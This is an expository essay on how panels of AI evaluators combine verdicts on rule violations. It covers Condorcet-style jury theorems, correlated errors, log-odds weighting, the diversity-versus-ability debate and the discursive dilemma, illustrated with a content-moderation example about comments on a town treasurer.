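# Groups of AI evaluators and norm decisions: voting, deliberation and shared errors

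## Norm decisions, AI evaluators and what would count as better

An AI evaluator is an AI model that judges a text, an action or the output of another AI system. Most current evaluators are large language models (LLMs), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and many papers call these "LLM judges". The user gives the model instructions and an item to judge, and the model returns a score, a preference or a verdict. Some evaluators judge quality, such as which of two summaries is clearer. Others make norm decisions, which are judgments about whether a rule, policy or shared standard allows an act or output. For example, a social media company might ask a model whether a post breaks its guidelines.

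Developers turned to these models because human raters are slow and expensive and often disagree, while older automatic metrics, which compare a text with a reference answer, work only where such an answer exists (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*). A language model can read a rubric and apply it to any number of texts. Developers now use its verdicts to rank AI systems, filter training data and reward models during training. In Constitutional AI, a training method from the company Anthropic, a model judges which of two responses better follows a principle from a written list. Those judgments then shape the model being trained, so an evaluator's interpretation of a rule can affect how another system behaves.

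You et al. write the basic case as ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the item being judged, C is its context (such as the text of the rule) and ŷ is the verdict. Information missing from x and C can affect the verdict only if the model learned it in training. When a rule concerns people's intentions, x and C may leave out much of the relevant information.

### A rule against humiliating comments

Suppose a discussion platform bans comments that both (P) target a person and (Q) are meant to humiliate. In a thread about a town's library budget, a user writes of Dana, the town treasurer, "Someone get Dana a calculator, and a grown-up to work it for her." P plainly holds. Q is harder to judge because the same words could be a jibe at an official's bad arithmetic or the latest in a string of posts by someone who wants to shame her into quitting.

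Real policies contain rules much like this one. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave AI models the guidelines of the social network Bluesky, which forbid "malicious content to humiliate individuals". The same instructions exempt crude language that does not attack a specific person or group.

A platform that asks evaluators separately about P and Q, then derives the verdict by logic, may ban a different set of comments from one that asks whether the rule has been broken. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) compared these two methods using human raters. The researchers invented four codes, covering office dress, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments, and collected 2,000 images or texts for each. For each item, twenty raters answered only factual questions (is this dog large?),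 and the researchers worked out from the answers whether the item broke the code. Another twenty saw the code itself and said whether the item broke it. Judging the rule directly produced fewer violations, with an average gap of under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. A difference remained when the first group was told what setting the questions were about. The size of the gap for the platform's rule is hard to predict, because the study's codes deliberately left out intent and treated any one feature as enough for a violation.

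If three evaluators read the comment about Dana, they form a panel, meaning several evaluators whose judgments on the same case are combined into one decision. The aggregation rule is the procedure for combining them. If two of the three vote to ban, the comment comes down under majority rule and stays up under a rule that requires unanimity to ban.

The evaluators might also deliberate, seeing each other's answers or reasons in one or more rounds and possibly revising their own. Many papers call this "multi-agent debate". The dissenter could point out that the thread was about Dana's figures, and another evaluator might change its vote. Or the dissenter might adopt the other two's answer only because it is outnumbered. A survey by You and colleagues treats this exchange as different in kind from voting. It includes systems where one evaluator reassesses a judgment in light of another's findings,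 and excludes those that merely repeat the same scoring task under different persona names.

### Four meanings of "better"

The most common test is whether a decision matches a reference standard, the answer researchers score it against. This standard may be an expert's ruling or the majority view of many raters. If the platform's senior moderator has ruled that the comment about Dana breaks the rule, an evaluator that bans it is scored as correct. "Better" has this meaning in Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, the classic mathematical case for majority voting.

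A panel might instead count as better if it matches the spread of human opinion. If 12 of 20 people would ban the comment and 8 would not, a panel that bans it unanimously matches the majority but hides the 8 who disagree. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) measure such splits in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*. They ask each rater whether a policy permits a case and whether it prohibits the case, then average the two answers into a judgment between 0 and 1, so a rater who says no to both scores 0.5. If x̄ is the mean over all raters, disagreement on the case is 4x̄(1 − x̄), which is 0 when everyone is sure of the same answer and 1 when the pool is evenly balanced. The 12–8 split gives 0.96.

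But a score of 1 can arise in two ways. Ten raters may be sure that the rule allows the comment while ten are sure that it does not, or all twenty may be unable to tell. Dong and colleagues' formula separates each rater's own uncertainty from differences between raters, but a vote tally does not, so a 2–1 split could reflect either. Designers also can't count on language models to reproduce human variety. When the team told a model only to adopt a stakeholder's identity and answer yes or no, the answers fell in a narrow range, and they had to add a step in which the model first wrote out that person's values and concerns.

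Good norm decisions are also consistent across like cases. If the platform removes the joke about Dana but leaves the same joke about the mayor, one of the two writers has a grievance, whichever decision was right. Courts manage this problem with precedent and with canons of interpretation, which are standard guides to reading a legal text. AI evaluators have no equivalent by default, according to *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025), which reports a test of five open-weight models. The models applied 56 rules, adapted from Anthropic's principles for Claude, to 1,000 real chatbot conversations. On 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that responses must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the figure was above 85%. Giving all five models the same interpretive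 strategy, such as reading a rule narrowly, generally reduced disagreement on the five most disputed rules, though for some rules only a few of the strategies helped.

He and colleagues measured whether different models agree on one case, which is not quite the same as whether one system treats like cases alike. Agreement between models still matters in practice, because a platform that switches models may change its rules without meaning to. An evaluator can also easily be consistent without making good decisions, for example by banning every comment that contains a name.

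The last criterion is acceptability to the people affected: Dana, the writer, and the users who will have to guess where the line is. They may care about reasons, a hearing or a chance to appeal, and they may need a body whose rulings everyone can treat as the common answer, which some legal theorists call a classification institution. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses *Snell*, an American insurance dispute that depended on whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping". Judge Newsom consulted a language model on the word's ordinary meaning. A judge would normally set out the competing definitions and justify a choice among them, but the model's reply presents one reading as if it were an empirical fact and hides the others. A panel of models might ease this objection by publishing its dissents, but could make it worse by publishing only a verdict, since five models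 sound more authoritative than one. This argument is about legitimacy and doesn't establish how litigants or users would react.

### Whether a norm question has a correct answer

Agreement with a reference standard counts as accuracy only if a right answer existed before anyone voted. Political theorists have argued over whether elections have such an answer. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, describe an epistemic view, on which there is a "procedure-independent fact of the matter" about the best outcome and a good voting rule tends to select that outcome. On the opposing, procedural view, no such fact exists, and an outcome is right because the right procedure produced it.

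The epistemic view can be applied to the comment about Dana in at least two ways. The answer might be a fact about what this community's rule requires, much as it is a fact that a certain chess move is illegal. Someone who thinks the rule foolish could still apply it correctly. Philosophers of law disagree about how far such facts reach. H. L. A. Hart held that general words have a core of settled meaning and a fringe where the rule doesn't settle the case and an official has to choose. Ronald Dworkin replied that even hard cases have a right answer, given by the best reading of the law as a whole. Alternatively, the answer might be a moral truth about whether it is wrong to humiliate Dana, regardless of what the platform wrote. In that case the rule, the raters and the senior moderator could all be mistaken, and researchers would have no answer key to prove it.

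If neither form is right, scoring a panel for accuracy makes no sense. That leaves the qualities of the procedure to compare. List and Goodin's examples include openness about how votes become decisions, reasoned discussion beforehand and a hearing for those affected.

It seems unnecessary to pick one view for the whole rule. Whether the comment targets a person is nearly a plain matter of fact. What the writer meant is also a fact, though the evaluator can rarely determine it. The difficulty is mostly with the word "humiliate", since the rule doesn't define how much ridicule is too much. The dispute also affects design less than one might expect when the only options are to ban or keep the comment. List and Goodin point out that epistemic and procedural democrats nearly all recommend majority voting for choices between two options. They no longer agree once the platform adds a third option,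 such as a warning label.

### How soft the standard can be: moderating Bluesky

Majumdar and colleagues scored models' norm decisions against a reference standard set by a small panel of people. They assembled 4,000 Bluesky posts in four equal sets: a random sample, posts that Bluesky's moderation service had labelled, unlabelled posts that closely resembled the labelled ones, and posts from verified organisations. Two of the authors judged every post against Bluesky's official definitions, and a third settled any disagreements that remained after discussion.

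By the usual measure that panel was in good order. The two main raters reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.813. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each answered yes or no at random, at their own overall rates. Suppose two moderators each ban 10 comments out of 100. If they chose those comments at random, they would be expected to agree 82% of the time, mostly on comments that both leave up. If they agree on 90 comments, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or only about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

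Even with a kappa of 0.813, labels can be doubtful where violations are rare. In the random sample of 1,000 posts, the two raters initially disagreed on 31, and only about 27 were finally labeled "unsafe". On that sample, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored an F1 of 0.60 and Bluesky's deployed system scored 0.22. (F1 combines the share of flagged posts that were real violations with the share of real violations that were flagged; 1 is perfect.) The gap is large, but it depends on those few unsafe posts, some of which may have been arguable.

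The softness is clearest where two models disagreed. Majumdar and colleagues compared Google's Gemma 4 with Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 on posts that Bluesky had already labelled. The models usually chose the same label. When they disagreed, they tended to cite different parts of the policy. One post, similar to the comment about Dana, directed a string of crude insults at a politician. Gemma labelled it rude and cited the ban on repeated personal attacks, while Qwen labelled it safe and cited the allowance for harsh criticism. Two of the researchers independently reviewed each disagreement and chose the better decision: Gemma's, Qwen's, both or neither. Their kappa was 0.27, which the researchers describe as only "fair". On posts that one model labelled rude and the other safe, the two reviewers agreed on the better decision 40% of the time.

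The 0.27 comes only from disputed posts, judged by two raters who were authors rather than professional moderators, so it does not describe content moderation in general. The raters also saw the posts without the surrounding conversation, which is a serious loss when the rule is about intent. Disputed posts are still the ones that matter for judging a panel. A panel that only votes can do better or worse than a member only where the members split, because a unanimous panel returns the verdict that any one of them would have given. In this study, people agreed little about what counted as "better" in those split cases.

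### What a panel has to beat

Majumdar and colleagues tested models one at a time. A study of panels needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline often determines the main finding.

Suppose three evaluators match the reference standard in 70%, 74% and 84% of cases, and a panel of the three matches it in 80%. The panel beats its members' average of 76%, but this shows only that voting is better than picking one of the three at random, which a platform has no good reason to do. The panel scores four points below its best member, so the platform would do better to run that model alone, at a third of the price. This comparison is fair only if the researcher identifies the best member on separate cases. Choosing it by its scores on the test itself overstates its accuracy, because the top score partly reflects luck.

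The panel should also be compared with one model sampled several times. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same model may ban the comment about Dana on one run and keep it on the next, and a majority over five runs can be steadier than any single run. If five different models do no better than five runs of one, any benefit over a single run came from repetition rather than variety. Deliberation uses many more model calls than a single vote, so it should be compared with a baseline that uses as many.

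A platform's users are most likely to ask how an AI panel compares with human reviewers, but that comparison is also the least well defined. The human reviewer could be a moderator with a few seconds per post, an expert with the whole thread open, or three experts who talk it over. The comparison also depends on where the reference standard came from. If human raters produced it, the rate at which they agree with one another is roughly the highest meaningful score, and a panel that agrees with them that often has little room to improve on that test.

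## Jury theorems and the effect of shared errors

A panel can be more accurate than its best single member only if the others are sometimes right where that member is wrong. Jury theorems are mathematical results that relate the accuracy of a group's vote to the accuracy of its members, the size of the group and the way the members' errors overlap. All of them take the epistemic view that there is a correct answer to find.

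### Condorcet's theorem

Condorcet considered a group that chooses by majority vote between two options, one of them correct. Every voter has the same probability of being right, which is above one half, and votes for the answer it believes correct. The voters are also independent, meaning that one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. Under these assumptions, a larger group (of odd size, to avoid ties) is right more often than a smaller one, and its accuracy approaches 100% as it grows.

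If three evaluators each judge 70% of comments correctly and their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78% of the time. With five evaluators the figure is 84%, and with nine it is 90%.

The approach to 100% follows from the law of large numbers, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. When many independent voters are each right with probability 0.7, the share of correct votes settles near 70%, which is a majority. It takes a little more work to show that every increase in size helps. Suppose two members join a panel of 2m + 1. They can change the result only if the old panel was split by a single vote, either because it was one vote short of the right answer and both newcomers are right, or because it had the right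 answer by one vote and both newcomers are wrong. The net gain in accuracy is

C(2m + 1, m) × (p(1 − p))^(m+1) × (2p − 1)

where C(2m + 1, m) is the number of ways to choose m members from 2m + 1. The last factor is positive only when p is above one half. At p = 0.7, going from one evaluator to three adds 8.4 percentage points, but going from seven to nine adds only 2.7, for the same two extra model calls.

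When each evaluator's accuracy is below one half, the same factor is negative, and adding voters makes the majority less accurate. If each evaluator is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of nine 27%. If an evaluator were that inaccurate on every kind of case, the platform could easily correct for it by reversing all its verdicts. An evaluator that does badly on only a particular kind of case is harder to notice.

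Modern versions of the theorem require each voter to be right more than half the time whichever option is correct. Evaluators may well fail this condition on rule violations. Suppose 10% of comments break the rule, and each evaluator recognises 95% of the permitted comments but only 40% of the violations. Its overall accuracy is about 90%. A panel of nine such evaluators, judging independently and deciding by majority vote, reaches 93% accuracy but catches only 27% of violations, compared with 40% for a single evaluator.

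How the platform frames the question can have a similar effect. People often miss the correct answer when it is very specific, such as a forecast that global temperature will rise by exactly 2.3 degrees, because neighbouring answers fit the evidence about as well. An evaluator asked whether a comment breaks one particular clause out of twenty may rarely choose that clause even when it is the right one, and a majority would then choose it even less often.

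List and Goodin extended the theorem to any finite number of options, where the one with the most votes wins. Each voter then only needs to be more likely to pick the correct option than any particular wrong one. For example, if the platform can ban a comment, label it or leave it alone, a large enough group would nearly always choose correctly even if each evaluator were right only 40% of the time and made each of the two mistakes 30% of the time.

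### When evaluators are wrong together

Independence is a strong assumption to make about AI models. How strongly their errors correlate in practice has to be measured by experiment, but the accuracy a group would lose at a given level of correlation can be calculated in advance.

Suppose again that nine evaluators are each right 70% of the time. In 40% of cases something they have in common settles the matter for all of them, so that a single draw, right with probability 0.7, fixes all nine votes. In the other 60% they vote independently. The panel's accuracy is

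0.4 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.90 = 0.82

or 82%, compared with 90% for nine fully independent evaluators. More members can improve only the second term. Even if the panel never erred when voting independently, it would reach 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.88. In the remaining 12% of cases every member is wrong, however many there are, and no aggregation rule that only counts votes can distinguish these cases from the ones where every member is right.

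Shared errors also make a unanimous verdict less reliable. If nine independent evaluators with 70% accuracy all agree, they are right more than 99.9% of the time. In the example with common draws, a unanimous panel is right only 72% of the time, hardly better than one evaluator. A platform that skips human review when verdicts are unanimous would be relying heavily on the evaluators' errors being independent.

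Error correlation, written r, is the usual summary of this kind of overlap. It is 0 when evaluators' errors are unrelated and 1 when they always err on the same cases. In the example r is 0.4. From r and the panel size k one can compute the effective number of votes:

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The formula comes from comparing variances. The share of correct votes among k independent votes has variance p(1 − p)/k. A correlation of r between votes multiplies that variance by 1 + (k − 1)r, because the errors no longer cancel as well. The effective number is the number of independent votes that would give the same variance. For nine evaluators with r = 0.4, it is 9/4.2, or about 2.1. Ninety evaluators would raise it to only 2.46, and it cannot exceed 1/r, or 2.5 here.

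The effective number of votes measures how precisely the panel's vote share estimates the members' average tendency. Accuracy depends instead on which side of one half the vote share falls on in each case, so an effective number of about two does not mean that nine correlated evaluators are as accurate as two independent ones. The panel above has 2.1 effective votes and is right 82% of the time, while a majority of three independent evaluators is right only 78% of the time.

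Correlation can also lower a panel's accuracy far more than the formula implies. Nine evaluators might each be right 98% of the time on easy cases, which make up about 52% of the total, and 40% of the time on the rest, voting independently on any given case. Their average accuracy is still 70%, r is 0.4, and the effective number of votes is 2.1. But the panel's majority is right only 65% of the time, so the platform would do better with a single evaluator.

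### Cases that mislead most of the panel

Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann revised Condorcet's theorem to allow for such cases. They describe a government that asks a group of economists, late in 2007, whether a recession is coming (Dietrich and Spiekermann 2012). The economists are not allowed to talk to each other, but they all read the same balance sheets, which make the banks look healthier than they are, and interpret them with the same mistaken assumptions about risk. No economist's vote affects another's, but the votes are correlated because they have common causes.

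Dietrich and Spiekermann solve this by defining a "problem" as the correct answer together with all the circumstances that influence more than one voter. Once the problem is fixed, votes vary only because of individual quirks, so it becomes reasonable to assume that they are independent. But voters can no longer be assumed to have an accuracy above one half on every problem, since some problems include misleading evidence. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore assume only that easy problems are at least as common as correspondingly hard ones. If pₓ is a voter's accuracy on problem x, a value of 0.6 must be at least as likely as 0.4, 0.8 at least as likely as 0.2, and so on. They also assume that pₓ is the same for every voter.

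Under these assumptions larger groups still do better, but they no longer approach perfection. The accuracy of the majority tends to

Pr(pₓ > ½) + ½ Pr(pₓ = ½)

which is the share of problems on which a member is individually likelier to be right than wrong, plus half the share on which members are no better than a coin. If 80% of problems are easy in this sense and 20% are hard, an ever larger panel tends to 80%.

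The 88% ceiling follows from this result. Members are more likely to be right than wrong in the 60% of cases where they vote independently and in the 28% where the common draw is right. In the second example the limit is 52%, and accuracy falls towards it as the panel grows. The theorem does not imply that accuracy will rise there, because members are right only 40% of the time on nearly half of the cases, with no matching set of cases on which they are right 60% of the time.

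Dietrich and Spiekermann give a more extreme example, in which voters are right 99% of the time on half of all problems and 49% of the time on the other half. Each voter is right 74% of the time on average, yet a huge group is right only 50% of the time. Accuracy falls this far only with thousands of voters, and a group of nine would still be right about 74% of the time. For AI panels of any likely size, problems on which each evaluator is right slightly less than half the time do little harm. Problems that most members get wrong are more dangerous. If each evaluator has a 30% chance of being right on a case, a majority of nine has a 10% chance.

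AI evaluators' votes have common causes much like those of the economists' votes, and keeping the models from seeing each other's votes removes none of them. If the platform shows every model the comment about Dana without the writer's earlier posts, they all lack the evidence that might reveal a campaign to shame her. If every example of humiliation in their shared prompt contains a slur, they may all pass a politely worded insult. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry includes shared language, concepts and methods among the common causes of human votes, and training data can supply all of these to a model. Different companies train on overlapping collections of text from the web. If that text mostly presents mockery of local officials as harmless fun, models from several companies may learn to treat it that way.

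The jury theorem fits one model sampled repeatedly better than it fits a group of people, because separate runs with the same prompt and comment differ only by the randomness in generating text and are therefore independent. As the number of runs grows, the majority verdict on each case tends to the one the model is more likely to give, so accuracy tends to the share of cases on which that verdict is correct. Repeated sampling can remove random variation in the verdicts, but it doesn't correct cases where the model is more likely to be wrong than right. A panel of different models may correct some of these errors if the other models tend to give the right verdict on the same cases.

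Adding evaluators is also different from adding evidence. The encyclopedia contrasts voters who interpret the same material with doctors who each run a separate test on a patient. Each test adds information, although the tests can share a cause of error, such as something unusual in the patient's body. Nine models reading one comment are like nine doctors looking at the same test result. If the comment and its context fit both a joke and an attempt to humiliate, even someone who interprets them perfectly will sometimes be wrong about which it was.

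#### Deliberation and copying

Dietrich and Spiekermann's version treats discussion as one more common cause that belongs to the problem, so its effect depends on whether it makes members more likely to be right on a given case. Theorists used to worry that discussion would ruin a jury by destroying independence. In the example with easy and hard cases, suppose the evaluators exchange evidence, their accuracy on the hard cases rises from 40% to 60%, and their votes remain independent after the exchange. An individual evaluator's accuracy then rises from 70% to 80%, and a panel of nine improves from 65% to 87%, because majority voting now amplifies correct judgments on the hard cases instead of mistakes. An exchange that spread a misleading argument would have the opposite effect.

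The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron distinguished between a voter who is persuaded by another's argument and one who votes a certain way just because the other did. Researchers who study AI panels call the second behaviour conformity. Jury theorists often model it with an "opinion leader", whose judgment each voter copies with some fixed probability. *Jury Theorems*, a handbook chapter by Dietrich and Spiekermann, reports that a very large group remains reliable only if that probability is below 1 − 1/(2p), where p is the probability that a voter who ignores the leader is right. When the leader is wrong, only the voters who ignored the leader can be right, and if too many copy, the correct votes no longer add up to a majority.

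For evaluators with 70% accuracy, the threshold is about 29%. If each copies an equally skilled leader 40% of the time, a panel of nine is right 78% of the time, but a very large panel is right only 70% of the time, the same as the leader alone. The error correlation here is only 0.16. The table compares the four arrangements, all with members that are 70% accurate.

| How the members' errors are related | Error correlation | Effective votes among nine | Accuracy of nine | Accuracy of a very large panel |
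|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 9 | 90% | near 100% |
| One common draw in 40% of cases | 0.40 | 2.1 | 82% | 88% |
| Easy cases (98% right) and hard cases (40% right) | 0.40 | 2.1 | 65% | 52% |
| Each copies an opinion leader 40% of the time | 0.16 | 3.9 | 78% | 70% |

An average error correlation is thus not enough to predict how well a panel will do. A developer also needs to know how accuracy is spread across cases, especially the number of cases on which most of the candidate models are wrong.

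### Evaluators of unequal skill

Condorcet assumed that all voters are equally likely to be right. Suppose instead that one evaluator is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time, all independently. The majority is right if all three evaluators are right (probability 0.324), if the strong evaluator and exactly one weak evaluator are right (0.432), or if only the two weak evaluators are right (0.036). The majority is therefore right about 79% of the time, 11 percentage points less than the strong evaluator alone.

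Adding a weaker member therefore lowers the group's average skill, but the new member may also help outvote another member's mistake. If each new voter is enough worse than the last, a majority can become less accurate as the group grows and end up no better than a coin toss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses one way to avoid this, drawing members at random from a fixed pool. That is a helpful model of democracy, where excluding less competent citizens would be objectionable for reasons other than accuracy. A platform has no duty to include weaker AI models, so it can drop them if it can identify them.

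When the skills are known, weighting the votes is better than counting them. The best weight for an evaluator with accuracy p is its log-odds,

w = ln(p / (1 − p))

and the panel chooses the option whose supporters have the larger total weight. The logarithm comes from Bayes' rule. If violations and permitted comments are equally common, and an evaluator is equally good at recognising both, its vote to ban multiplies the odds of a violation by p/(1 − p). Independent votes multiply together, so their logarithms add. An evaluator that is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one that is right less often gets a negative weight, which amounts to reversing its vote.

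In the example, the weights are 2.20 for the strong evaluator and 0.41 for each weak one. The weighted vote therefore always matches the strong evaluator's, and accuracy returns to 90%, the same as using that evaluator alone. With accuracies of 80%, 70% and 70%, the two weaker evaluators together outweigh the strongest (1.69 against 1.39), so a simple majority is the best rule, and it is right 83% of the time.

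This calculation can also help detect shared errors. The earlier panel, whose members had accuracies of 70%, 74% and 84%, scored 80%. If the members were independent, their majority would be right 86% of the time. Unequal skill cannot explain the difference, so unless it is due to chance in a small test, the members must be making some of the same mistakes.

In practice nobody knows the evaluators' exact skills. *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei, 2025) studies how much this matters, using academic peer review as its model. In its main example, five experts are right 60%, 60%, 60%, 70% and 90% of the time. A simple majority is right 82% of the time, and the best possible weights give the 90% expert full control. A fallible overseer then sets the weights by estimating how often each expert would agree with the overseer's own view. An overseer who is right only 60% of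 the time greatly underrates the best expert, but the panel is still right 89.8% of the time. The panel's accuracy depended mostly on ranking the experts in roughly the right order and knowing which of them were better than chance. An overseer who is right 40% of the time gets the order backwards, and the panel is then wrong about nine times in ten.

This robustness depends on the experts being independent, as Abramowitz and colleagues assumed. Suppose a panel contains three copies of a model that is right 80% of the time and one unrelated model that is right 90% of the time. Log-odds weights give the copies 1.39 each, or 4.16 together, against 2.20 for the better model. The copies therefore decide every vote, and the panel is right 80% of the time, even though all the skills are known exactly. Weights for AI evaluators should therefore reflect how similar the evaluators are as well as how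 accurate. A developer must estimate both from cases with trusted answers, and there may be few of those for the most disputed norm decisions, as in the study of Bluesky posts.

### The argument that diversity beats ability

If similar evaluators make similar mistakes, it might be worth choosing less accurate ones that are more varied. The best-known argument for this is Hong and Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). They simulated a search for high values among 2,000 points on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each problem solver had a list of three step lengths, such as 1, 4 and 11. It checked the points at those distances ahead, moved whenever it found a higher value, and stopped when none of the three points was higher. Group members took turns, each starting where the previous one had stopped, until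 none of them could find a higher value.

Hong and Page compared the ten best individual solvers with ten chosen at random. With steps of up to 12, the random group reached an average value of 94.5 and the best group 92.6. With steps of up to 20, the scores were 96.1 and 93.5. They attributed the difference to the best solvers having similar lists and so getting stuck in the same places. The random group was more varied, and its members were only slightly weaker individually. In one typical run they averaged 85.6 when working alone, and the ten best averaged 87.1. With twenty members in each group, the best group was more varied and the gap narrowed to about one point.

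The paper also contains a theorem, for which Hong and Page assumed that no solver always finds the best point, that at least one solver can improve on every other point, and that one solver is better than all the rest. Under these assumptions, there are group sizes for which a randomly drawn group outperforms a group of the best solvers selected from a larger random pool. Page later wrote that the claim that diversity trumps ability is as true as 1 + 1 = 2.

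In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014) argued that the theorem is false as printed and trivial once corrected. It fails if two points can have the same value, because a solver might then move from one to the other without improving anything. The corrected proof relies on having many copies of each solver. In Thompson's example, there are six distinct solvers, and fifty random draws will almost certainly include all six, which together always find the best point. The fifty best out of 10,000 draws will almost certainly all be copies of the top solver, which sometimes gets stuck. The first group's win is unsurprising, and it depends on copies that an employer choosing among real applicants does not have.

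Thompson also reran Hong and Page's simulation and got the same result. But when she assembled groups that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure, every one did worse than the median of 200 random groups. She concluded that the benefit came from randomness, which computer scientists have long known can improve a search.

Daniel Kuehn defended the theorem in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, where he called Thompson's mathematical criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to its validity. He thought she misunderstood how social scientists use mathematics but found her point about randomness valuable. Samuli Reijula and Jaakko Kuorikoski replicated Hong and Page's models in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*. They accepted that diversity may sometimes beat ability but found the models inadequate for establishing if and when it does. The simulation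 does seem to support the narrower point that a group chosen only by individual scores may be full of near-duplicates. Thompson's rerun is good evidence against maximising difference for its own sake.

A more basic difficulty is that norm decisions lack the visible score that Hong and Page's search relies on. In that search, everyone can see the value of a solution, so one member who finds a better one improves the result for the whole group. An evaluator that correctly sees the comment about Dana as a joke has no such score to show the other two, and if they disagree, it loses the vote. The argument might carry over to deliberation, where members can sometimes recognise a good reason once someone has stated it, but it doesn't carry over to voting alone.

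Karge (2025), in *When Diversity in Voting Trumps Ability*, asked the same question about voting, using the opinion-leader model. In this model a group is more diverse if its members are less likely to copy the leader. Let π be the probability of copying and Δp the margin by which members, left to themselves, favour the correct option over any wrong one. One group has a margin larger by λ, and the other has a copying probability lower by ε. The more diverse group has the better guaranteed chance of success when

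ε ≥ λ(1 − π) / (1 + Δp)

With π = 0.2, Δp = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 0.053, so reducing the copying probability from 20% to just under 15% would outweigh a ten-point advantage in competence. However, Karge's inequality compares lower bounds on the two groups' success, so the group with the higher bound may not be the more accurate one. The model also covers only correlation that comes from copying. Two AI evaluators that never copy anyone might still misread the same jokes because they learned from the same text.

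## Voting rules and decisions that rest on several findings

The jury theorems treat a norm decision as one question, but most rules have several conditions. The platform's rule has two: a comment breaks it only if (P) the comment targets a person and (Q) the writer meant to humiliate. A panel can vote on each condition or on the verdict, and the two methods can give opposite results from the same individual judgments.

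### The discursive dilemma

The comment about Dana plainly targets her, but another in the same thread is vaguer: "Whoever added this up should wear a dunce cap to the next meeting." Evaluator A thinks that the writer wants to shame Dana and that everyone knows she did the adding. Evaluator B agrees that the comment targets Dana but takes the dunce cap as a joke. Evaluator C sees a real attempt to humiliate the finance office rather than a particular person.

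| | P: targets a person | Q: meant to humiliate | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator A | yes | yes | yes |
| Evaluator B | yes | no | no |
| Evaluator C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each evaluator's answers are consistent with the rule, but if the panel takes a majority vote on every column, it finds that the comment meets both conditions and doesn't break the rule. *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) traces the modern study of this problem to two legal scholars, Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. Their example was a court of three judges who must decide whether a contract forbade some action and whether the defendant did it. Lawyers call the court's problem the doctrinal paradox, and the general version is called the discursive dilemma.

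With more conditions, a group that votes on each one separately can even adopt a plan that none of its members supports. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, describe three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each would agree only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each rejects a different one of these conditions, so all three oppose giving up the pay rise. But each condition has a 2–1 majority, so a vote on the conditions would approve the sacrifice.

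### What a panel has to give up

List and Pettit proved that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. Once a panel has to judge two separate propositions and their conjunction ("P and Q"), no procedure can satisfy all of these conditions:

- Universal domain: the procedure works for every combination of consistent and complete judgments that the evaluators might submit.
- Collective rationality: the panel's own judgments are always consistent and complete. "Complete" means that for each proposition the panel accepts either it or its negation.
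- Systematicity: the panel's judgment on a proposition depends only on the evaluators' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.
- Anonymity: all evaluators count equally, so swapping two evaluators' answers changes nothing.

The proof is short for three evaluators. Systematicity and anonymity mean that the panel's judgment on a proposition can depend only on how many evaluators accept it. In the dunce-cap case, two accept P, two accept Q and two accept "no violation", so the panel must accept all three propositions or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, collective rationality requires it to accept their negations, so it also contradicts itself by holding that the comment meets neither condition but breaks the rule.

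A panel can escape the impossibility result by giving up any one of its conditions. Giving up universal domain means relying on the evaluators' disagreements to follow a pattern. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) shows that majority voting stays consistent if the members can be lined up so that, on every proposition, those who accept it are on one side and those who reject it are on the other. The panel's judgments are then those of the member in the middle. Evaluators that differ only in strictness would fit this pattern: the strictest finds both conditions met, the middle one finds only P met, and the most lenient finds neither met. But a platform can't count on this, and B and C already break the pattern by clearing the comment for different reasons.

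Giving up collective rationality lets the panel leave some propositions undecided. Suppose it accepts a proposition only with more than two thirds of the votes. A consistent evaluator accepts at most two of P, Q and "no violation", so the three can't all get more than two thirds. The panel never contradicts itself, but with three members it needs unanimity for any finding, and in the dunce-cap case it would make none. The platform would then need a default, such as leaving the comment up or sending it to a human.

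Without anonymity, one evaluator could decide everything, a solution that List calls "degenerate". Less extreme inequality doesn't help much. If the three votes have weights of 3, 2 and 2, for example, any two evaluators still outvote the third and the contradiction returns. Letting one evaluator decide is less objectionable on an AI panel than in a democracy, since no model has a right to vote, but the panel loses any benefit from the other members' judgments.

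Courts and platforms usually give up systematicity instead, by treating the conditions and the verdict differently. In premise-based voting, the panel votes on P and on Q and derives the verdict from the results. In conclusion-based voting, each evaluator reaches its own verdict and the panel votes only on those. Under premise-based voting, the panel bans the dunce-cap comment even though two of the three evaluators would leave it up. Under conclusion-based voting, the comment stays up, but the panel could not tell a user who reported it which condition it failed to meet, because a majority thinks it met each one.

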